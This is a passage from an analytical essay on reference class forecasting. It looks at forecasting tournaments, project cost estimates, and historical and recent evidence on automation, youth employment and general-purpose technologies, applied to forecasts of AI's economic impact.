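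Choosing the class is still partly a matter of judgement, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls "both art and science". For *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which features make two projects alike, then built classes from 52 real projects by matching on one to six of those features. Matching on one feature improved duration forecasts by about 2 percentage points, matching on five by about 7, and matching on six by slightly less than 7. Cost forecasts improved by about 1 point with one feature and 4 with five. The researchers concluded that the closer match was worth the loss of cases, which supports Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes. But five features, even with only two values each, would divide the 52 projects among 32 possible classes. Their later article,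 *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), warned that smaller classes make the results less reliable.

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting also predicted the cost and duration of real projects better than two standard techniques. One, Monte Carlo simulation, runs a model of the project many times with random delays and costs. The other, earned value management, projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far.

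Financial forecasters can use data to choose the reference class. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a way to correct analysts' sales forecasts by finding a separate group of peers for each company. The best group is the one whose predicted distribution of sales comes closest to the actual distribution. Like Cheng's proposal for the courts, this method chooses the class by measurement. It depends on having thousands of known outcomes for comparison.

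### The Good Judgment Project

Students and builders forecast their own work, and are usually too optimistic. The Good Judgment Project tested the outside view on world events. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on political and economic questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attributed the win to training, the use of teams and prediction markets, the grouping of the best performers into elite teams of superforecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts.

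The training took less than an hour a year. Forecasters learned to start from the base rate of a comparison class, another name for a reference class, and then adjust it, as Kahneman had recommended. They also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, change their minds in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training and compared their Brier scores. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, across all possible answers. Someone who gives 70% to an event that occurs scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Over four years, people with the probability training scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%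 better than people without it, which is a good result for an hour of training. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception in a field with little evidence that training people out of their biases improves their decisions.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year the researchers also tested a course on scenario thinking, which taught people to question assumptions, identify what was driving events, and imagine the best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to the inside view, and it improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the probability course. The researchers merged the two courses from the second year, so the later results don't show how much each contributed.

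Chang and colleagues did find one piece of more direct evidence. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts explained by comparison classes were more accurate than those explained by no principle. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, comparison classes were the only one with a significant link to better scores. Looking at other perspectives and reviewing one's past forecasts were linked to worse scores. The researchers thought reviews were linked to worse scores because people mostly wrote them after getting something wrong.

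Each score was relative to other people's scores on the same question, so the link between using comparison classes and accuracy can't just reflect easier questions. But nobody assigned the principles at random, so people who think of comparison classes may be better forecasters in other ways. Chang and colleagues wrote that it would be going too far to say the other principles played no role. Training, practice and mental ability together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

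Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, working in teams and grouping top performers improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give high chances to events that happen and low chances to events that don't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of a class can be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, so forecasting well requires both finding the base rate and adjusting it for each case.

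### The Renzettis' pet

The popular account of the project is *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Their main example is an imaginary family, the Renzettis, who live in a small house. Frank is a bookkeeper, Mary works part-time at a day care centre, and they have a five-year-old son and a grandmother living with them. Tetlock and Gardner ask how likely the family is to have a pet.

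When estimating how likely a family is to have a pet, most people start with the details of the family. An only child might want a dog, but the house is small. Tetlock and Gardner say that a superforecaster first looks up what share of American households have a pet, which was about 62%, and only then considers the child and the size of the house. The order matters because people adjust from whatever number they think of first, and usually not by enough. A person who starts from the details might begin at any number, whereas the 62% at least reflects how common pets are.

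They give the same advice for events that look unique, such as the hunt for a fugitive warlord or a stand-off between Greece and its creditors. The forecaster should search creatively for comparisons and ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" This is good advice, but it leaves open what counts as "this sort", which is where the reference class problem starts. The problem doesn't arise for the Renzettis because any sensible class would put the forecast somewhere in the middle of the scale, even though households with small children, or with a grandparent at home, might own pets at somewhat different rates. The candidate classes for AI catastrophe give forecasts that are much further apart, and adjusting them by a few points won't reconcile them.

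### Listing analogies before forecasting

When there are too few cases for a base rate, a forecaster can still use analogies systematically. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts by choosing from a list of possible outcomes. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing.

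Other experts listed every similar case they could think of, rated how similar each one was to the conflict, and noted which of the possible outcomes it matched. An administrator then derived the forecast from their lists and ratings, so the experts had less room to reason their way to a conclusion they already favoured. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

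This is the most encouraging result for people who compare AI with a handful of past events, because it shows that a few cases can help even when they are too few for statistics. But all eight conflicts were of a kind that experts had seen before. Economists have direct experience of the China shock and the spread of computers, but not of the Industrial Revolution. Green and Armstrong also designed their procedure to prevent the person who picks the analogy from drawing the conclusion, and in most public arguments about AI the same person does both.

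### Telling language models to use several classes

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) directly tested Muehlhauser's advice to combine several reference classes, using language models instead of people. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that would be settled in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a simple request for a probability with 37 prompts that added instructions, one of which asked for a weighted combination of reference classes.

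The Brier scores in this experiment run from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how much some of the instructions changed the score. A negative change means the forecasts became more accurate.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
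| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Combine several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Start from a prior and update it on each piece of evidence | +0.030 |

Only the last of these effects was statistically significant in the main analysis, and it made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models, the first two instructions improved forecasts by a small but significant amount, and combining several classes brought no significant gain. In a second experiment, a prompt that joined the first two instructions did no better than the bare request.

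This is weak evidence against Muehlhauser's method. The models dated from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. They couldn't look anything up and were only slightly better than chance to begin with. Some of the questions were also inherently close to coin tosses, such as whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher in a week's time, and a list of reference classes can't help much with those. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which anyone asked for several weighted classes and scored the result, and it found almost no effect.

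### Decades, small classes and events without precedent

Every result so far comes from forecasts that researchers could check fairly soon. The students finished within weeks, and each round of the Good Judgment Project's tournament lasted less than a year. Construction projects take longer, but the reference class for roads had 172 of them. Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on such short-term questions, and have since tended to underestimate the progress of AI. Some AI forecasters therefore think that people apply this evidence far too broadly.

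Tetlock is sceptical of long-range forecasting. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, he asked experts to rate the chances of three possible outcomes for political and economic events, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Collins summarises the project in *Expert Political Judgment*. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did at least as well as the experts. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. He also agreed with Kahneman and the essayist Nassim Taleb that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The Clark Center asked its economists about AI and unemployment over the same ten-year span.

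Tetlock has since qualified this a little. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and three colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts forecast two things that seldom change: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. So predictability fades at different speeds for different subjects, and slow-moving subjects with low base rates are the most favourable for long-range forecasting. The experts also had several decades of nuclear proliferation to draw on, a longer history than anyone has for advanced AI.

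Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. He thinks this seldom matters because most projects use well-known technology. His view is reasonable for road projects, but both AI debates are largely about whether AI is an exception.

The tournaments included events that had never happened before, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. Chang and colleagues argue that comparison classes helped even with questions that sceptics call unique. They have a point, since Greece's exit would have been the first from the eurozone but not the first from a currency union. Forecasts of very unlikely events are harder to test. Suppose one forecaster gives an unprecedented event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. On the 0-to-1 scale their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001,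 roughly a hundredth of the small gain that language models got from starting with a base rate. Even if 100 independent events of this kind all failed to happen, the record would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

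## Past automation and past alarms

Economists who forecast jobs have more evidence to draw on than people who forecast unprecedented events, because inventors have been building labour-saving machines for more than two centuries. The usual reassuring argument is that earlier waves of automation did not cause lasting mass unemployment, so AI, as another wave of automation, probably won't either. Samuelson's comment in the Clark Center poll, that AI will eliminate many types of job and open up many new ones, is a version of this argument. The argument fails if the history is less comforting than most economists believe, or if AI differs from earlier machines in a way that matters for jobs.

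### American jobs since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census data to measure how fast the mix of American jobs has changed. They sorted jobs into about 20 groups and defined "churn" as the sum of the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting both gains and losses as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for instance, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4.

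By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970 and the calmest was 1990 to 2017. Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970. Blue-collar work fell from about 40% of employment in 1960 to 20% in 2010. The two together employed about four-fifths of American workers in 1880 and employ less than a quarter now, but the country has not run out of jobs. Professional work, from teaching to engineering, grew from under 10% of employment to about 45%.

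This is good evidence that an economy can survive the loss of most of its old jobs, but churn doesn't measure unemployment. It is calculated from each occupation's share of total employment, so it would be zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers at once. To show that people kept working, Deming and colleagues point out that the employed share of the population is substantially higher than it was in 1964. Much of that increase came from women taking paid jobs. Men's labour force participation fell over the same decades, and the automation of factory work hit less educated men hardest. This is the pattern Hurst described to the Clark Center.

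The lesson a forecaster draws from the automation of telephone switching depends on which workers they follow. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, at a time when operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times. They found that most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but women who came of working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. Ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

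### The hand spinners

Many economic historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that new machines have ever put large numbers of people out of work for long. Schneider argues in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that this happened to British women who spun yarn at home. Schneider estimates that about 8% of the British population, or 700,000 people, worked as hand spinners in 1770, nearly all of them women. A working-paper version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20% of women and children. Machines took over nearly all of this work within a few decades, and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Workers smashed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet contained a proposal to tax the machines.

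Britain had no unemployment statistics then, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources. The most useful is a survey for the 1834 commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider also looked at places in the survey that the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Women could find work in all of them in Young's day, but by the 1830s half reported only little or irregular work. The new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

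Parish officials' replies about poverty are weaker evidence than a labour survey, and they can't show how many women went without work. But the claim that work for women became scarce and stayed scarce for decades looks sound, since spinning had been their largest source of income outside farming and the factories replaced only a small part of it. Schneider calls the case atypical because so many people did the work and the machines improved so much. People expect AI to share both features, which is a reason to give the case more weight in this debate.

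Counting this disputed episode as a case of lasting mass unemployment doubles the forecast from Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an event on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. One case among three waves of automation raises the forecast from 20% to 40%, and one among 24 general-purpose technologies raises it from about 4% to about 8%.

Early industrial Britain also looks bad to a forecaster who measures pay instead of jobs. *The Digital Engels' Pause* (Machajewski, 2026) reports estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen, who named the period after Friedrich Engels.

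| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Real wages grew about two and a half times over the 120 years, which is why people remember industrialisation as good for workers. But they rose by only about 0.2% a year in the first 60 years, and nobody already working in 1780 saw much of the later growth. A base rate for the Clark Center's ten-year question should come from how workers fared within ten years of each new technology, which the long-run record doesn't show.

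### Why new work kept appearing

Economists usually explain the history with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. Cheaper production increases that demand by making people better off, so they buy more of everything, including things that still take human work. Firms also invent new tasks that people do better than machines, such as software development, which did not exist before computers.

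The arithmetic rests on an identity:

average pay = labour's share of output × output per worker

In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of output equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose a new machine cuts that share from 60% to 54%. Average pay rises by 8% if the machine raises output per worker by 20%, but falls by about 7% if it raises output by only 3%. Pay stays the same if output per worker rises by about 11%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine that replaces people without adding much output a "so-so" technology, and Deming and colleagues repeat the example of automated checkouts. If new tasks then bring people's share back to 60%, average pay ends up 3% higher than before the machine, even if the machine raised output by only 3%.

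Allen's figures fit this account. Pay relative to output per worker fell by about 23% between 1780 and 1840, as would happen if machines took over tasks faster than new ones appeared, and rose by about 17% over the next 60 years. The simplest version of the account assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, so it predicts low pay rather than unemployment. In a fuller version, falls in pay tend to correct themselves, because cheap labour makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people. This can take a long time, and it fails if machines can do every task cheaply enough.

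In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tested whether new tasks appear. They built a database of new job titles over eight decades and found that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. They also sorted patents by whether an invention automates what an occupation does or adds to what it can produce. Inventions that added to an occupation's output led to new titles and more demand for its workers, while automating inventions reduced both. According to Deming and colleagues, this pattern hurt factory workers and helped office clerks between 1940 and 1980.

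The 60% figure can't show that new work will appear whatever machines do, though it is often read that way. Many new titles are specialised versions of old jobs, and the figure doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. It does give a rough historical rate of replacement. If the shift was steady, a little over 1% of employment moved into new kinds of work each year, or about 11% in a decade. Automation that displaced people much faster than that would exceed the historical rate. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced the demand for labour more strongly since about 1980, while the inventions that increase it have not become more effective. The balance may therefore have been getting worse for workers well before ChatGPT.

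### Is AI another wave?

In the task model, workers recover from automation because people do the new tasks. Every earlier machine left them free to do so. A power loom, for example, could weave cloth but could not run the office of the company that sold it. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) identifies the central worry about AI as machines doing both the new work and the old. If so, labour's share would fall with each advance and not recover, and the 60% figure would describe a kind of recovery that no longer happened. One reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in the tasks at which they are least bad compared with AI. That guarantees them something to do but not a living wage, which is the point of the comparison with horses.

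Schneider and Vipond think that most economists look at the wrong part of the past. Computers since about 1970 mostly helped workers instead of replacing them, while the machines of 1750 to 1850 replaced human strength and dexterity on a huge scale. AI developers aim to replace human thinking in the same way. Schneider and Vipond argue that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent because of its scale. They add that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and today's statistical methods could not have predicted the following century. Their approach follows Reichenbach in looking for the closest match, but it leaves a class with only one member, which is an analogy and can't supply a base rate. That member is also the case in which workers did worst for longest.

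Models of AI and employment leave the answer equally open. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* describes one, calibrated to the US economy, in which workers and employers take time to find each other. It has three possible outcomes. In the first, firms don't adopt AI. In the second, they adopt some, productivity more than triples, and employment ends up 23% lower, with half the loss in the first five years. In the third, AI grows without limit and employment hardly changes. Plausible changes to the model's parameters can leave it with no single predicted path.

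*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides some direct evidence on new tasks from a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, such as accounting, law, journalism and teaching. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots said the tools had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. These tasks included checking AI output and fitting it into a company's routines. So AI created new work for people in its first two years, as the reassuring argument predicts. But the survey dates from late 2024, and better AI might be able to do the checking.

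### Young workers since 2022

If AI is going to hurt employment, the damage should start in the jobs it can already do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks a language model could take on or speed up.

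They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

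According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while other critics blamed remote work or over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in places before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and not an estimate of what AI caused.

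The best evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations there, but the decline was no greater in workplaces that had adopted chatbots than in others. They also found that using a chatbot had no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues likewise found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively employed no fewer people overall than other firms.

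A decline that is just as large in firms that don't use AI seems to have another cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI could affect both groups of firms. A company that expects AI to do the work next year may stop hiring juniors before it adopts any, and a company that has adopted AI may take business from one that hasn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems. The Danish data also end in December 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now.

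Two American central bank studies suggest that exposure to AI matters but does not explain most of the recent weakening in the labour market. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because hiring had slowed and not because more people had lost their jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that the rate at which unemployed people find jobs had fallen since mid-2023, and that workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the fall.

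Fairlie and Wu found that graduates' unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026. This finding and the payroll figures can both be true because the two studies measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a shop manager counts as a loss in the payroll study and as employed in Fairlie and Wu's. If most of the missing young programmers found other work, the reassuring argument is holding up so far. But newcomers are losing out in the payroll data of 2022 to 2026, which fits the history less well. When AT&T automated its exchanges, the existing operators suffered and the young women who came after them did not.

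### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for research and for new policies and institutions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

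Korinek gave the clearest reason for doubting the precedent, writing that "steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt" and that AI may allow only a few years. This argument doesn't depend on AI being able to do everything. In the task model, a slow technology gives firms time to invent new work and workers time to retire or retrain, while a fast one might displace as many people in five years as farm machinery did in fifty. The argument holds only if AI spreads through the economy much faster than electricity did, which is a separate question from how fast it improves. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when the statement came out, and a company selling AI has some interest in the belief that its product will change everything, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

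The list of names is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks. The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" transform the economy, and an economist can sign that while thinking it unlikely. Acemoglu signed, although Humlum and Vestergaard cite his forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Two months earlier, almost two-thirds of the Clark Center's panel had said they were uncertain about unemployment. The two results are compatible. Many economists no longer trust the record of past automation enough to forecast from it, and have not settled on another reference class.

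### Alarms that came to nothing

A sceptic can answer the statement with the record of past alarms about automation. People feared that machines would put them out of work long before AI. Schneider and Vipond list Aristotle, Ricardo and Marx among those who wrote about it, and Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in 1930. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation. In the 2010s Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in a much-cited paper that nearly half of American jobs were at risk from computers. Deming and colleagues found that this was one of the calmest periods in 140 years. The sceptic argues that if nearly all such alarms have been false, this one probably is too.

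This reference class consists of predictions rather than technologies, and it is hard to say which of them failed. It includes the protests against spinning machines in the 1770s and 1780s, and on Schneider's evidence the protesters were right. Deming and colleagues present Johnson's commission as an alarm because it proposed a guaranteed minimum income, but the commission argued in its 1966 report that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do, not which jobs would disappear. Some predictions have also not reached their deadlines. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's head of economics,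 Peter McCrory, as seeing no significant effect on the American labour market yet. That counts against the early part of Amodei's range, but the range runs to 2030.

A bigger difficulty is that the share of alarms that fail measures how reliable the people raising them are, not how dangerous technology is. Dozens of writers warned about computers, and each counts as a separate failure, though the computer is only one technology. Suppose that 5% of major technologies cause lasting mass unemployment, and that people raise the alarm over all of those and over 90% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then raises the chance only from 5% to about 5.5%. About 94.5% of alarms would be false, but that is no reason to go below 5%, because the 5% was not based on the alarms. A sceptic can fairly use the record to ignore the tone of a warning, but still has to answer each of the reasons it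 gives.

The same reasoning applies to predictions of catastrophe, many of which have also failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 2008 two men asked an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. People who doubt that AI threatens humanity often group warnings about it with these predictions. The record is especially uninformative about extinction, because anyone alive to read it would find that every such prediction had been wrong so far, however large the risks had been, short of certainty.

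Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act on the warnings. In the 1970s chemists warned that the gases in fridges and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and very little broke. It is hard to know how much of that money was necessary, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

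Suppose a forecaster lists ten past alarms. None ended in disaster, but four would have if nobody had acted. Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance of disaster (about 8%) when people respond as they usually have, and 5/12 (about 42%) when they don't respond. Someone forecasting what will happen with AI can use the 8% if governments and companies will react about as well as they did before. Someone deciding whether to take precautions needs the 42%, because the 8% applies only when people respond and so doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary.

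## General-purpose technologies

Korinek doubted that AI would give societies decades to adapt, as steam, electricity and computers did. Economists call those three general-purpose technologies, and many put AI in the same class. If AI belongs there, the slow pace at which the earlier technologies changed the economy is evidence against Korinek's view.

### Three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, defined general-purpose technologies by three criteria. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. It has a lot of room to improve. It also has innovational complementarities, meaning that improvements in it make research more productive in the industries that use it. For instance, cheaper computer chips let carmakers invent electronic fuel injection, and the carmakers' orders gave chip firms a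 reason to improve the chips further.

AI meets the first criterion fairly well. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI. Use was highest in management, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. AI easily meets the second criterion, since the chatbots of 2022 could not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

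The third is harder to judge. AI has clearly made research in mathematics more productive, but most businesses have seen little change. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Factory owners in 1900 might have said the same about electricity, so this isn't a strong reason to leave AI out.

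The criteria for a general-purpose technology don't cover whether it can act by itself or whether there is any work it cannot do. Someone who compares AI to a new species can therefore agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and think it belongs to another reference class too.

Scholars also disagree about which technologies belong in the class. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as examples from their own time. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2019 research brief by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, includes mass production and the factory system, which are ways of organising work. *AI and the Economy* includes the internal combustion engine and the Internet. The longest well-known list, by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, has 24 members, the number used to get the 4% chance under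 Laplace's rule. Even electricity's place is open to argument. Moser and Nicholas tested it against historical patent citations in a 2004 article, "Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?"

Economists tend to call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread. Many people in the 1950s expected nuclear power to transform the whole economy, but it isn't on the standard lists of general-purpose technologies. Because the class mostly leaves out technologies that didn't change the economy, forecasters can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to change the economy. The class is more useful for estimating how long the change would take.

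### The electric motor

The usual example of a slow change is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, repeats David's figures for 1900, two decades after Edison patented the light bulb. Only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

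Engineers had designed those factories for steam. One large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, which favoured cramped buildings of several floors, and the shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and saved little.

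The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then spread the factory over a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work, and workers could start and stop their own machines. This took new buildings, more training and different contracts. According to History News Network, David thought the First World War helped, because it led to controls on immigration and cut off the supply of cheap, untrained workers. American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, four decades after companies first sold electricity.

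A forecaster can ask which causes of the delay in David's account apply to AI. One cause was that old factories still worked, so their owners had no reason to replace them. This cause is much weaker for AI, which runs on computers that firms already have. Another was that firms had to discover by trial and error how to organise work around the new machines. Firms have to do the same with AI, but AI can help managers with the redesign, which electric motors could not do.

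### Delays in the statistics

In the full paper behind their brief, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this pattern as the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in things like new procedures and training, which national statistics mostly don't count as investment.

Suppose a company of 100 people sets ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls, although the ten are building something valuable. A few years later the same 100 people produce 20% more than they did at the start. Productivity now looks better than it is, because the statistics include the extra output but leave out the stock of know-how that helped produce it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

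The three economists corrected the American figures for this effect. Their estimate of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Most of the effect came from software, and a smaller part came from computer hardware. The effect of AI was small but growing when they wrote.

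In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found a slowdown in American productivity at the start of both the electrical era, which they date from 1894, and the computer era, which they date from 1971. The slowdown was deeper in the computer era. They thought the two eras were similar, while the economist Robert Gordon had argued that information technology was not as important as electricity.

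The J-curve makes it unsafe to infer from flat productivity statistics that AI is having little effect. The J-curve is also hard to refute in the short run, because weak productivity is consistent with both a technology that is about to raise productivity and one that never will.

Other studies measure how long technologies take to reach a country at all. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* later put the average at 41 years, for 31 technologies and 139 countries. Forecasters should be careful with these averages, because they include poor countries and old inventions, and most of the technologies are not usually classed as general-purpose. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies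 had arrived faster. Chatbots reached most of the world within months, so AI has already arrived much faster than these averages would suggest. But a technology can arrive in a country without being heavily used there. Developing economies used the technologies in the later study only about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

The two remaining cases, electricity and computers, can support an analogy but are too few to establish a base rate. Electricity took about 40 years to show up in productivity, and computers took about 25 if we count from 1971 to the revival of American productivity growth in the mid-1990s.

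### A small estimate and some larger ones

Economists' forecasts of what AI will add to productivity differ by a factor of 20 or more. Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest, at less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He calculated it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = share of work AI could affect × share of that worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

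Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by roughly 0.7% over a decade, assuming that it can affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that doing so would cut their costs by 14%. Goldman Sachs economists had estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker for ten years, once companies had adopted it widely. Output per worker usually moves somewhat more than total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68.

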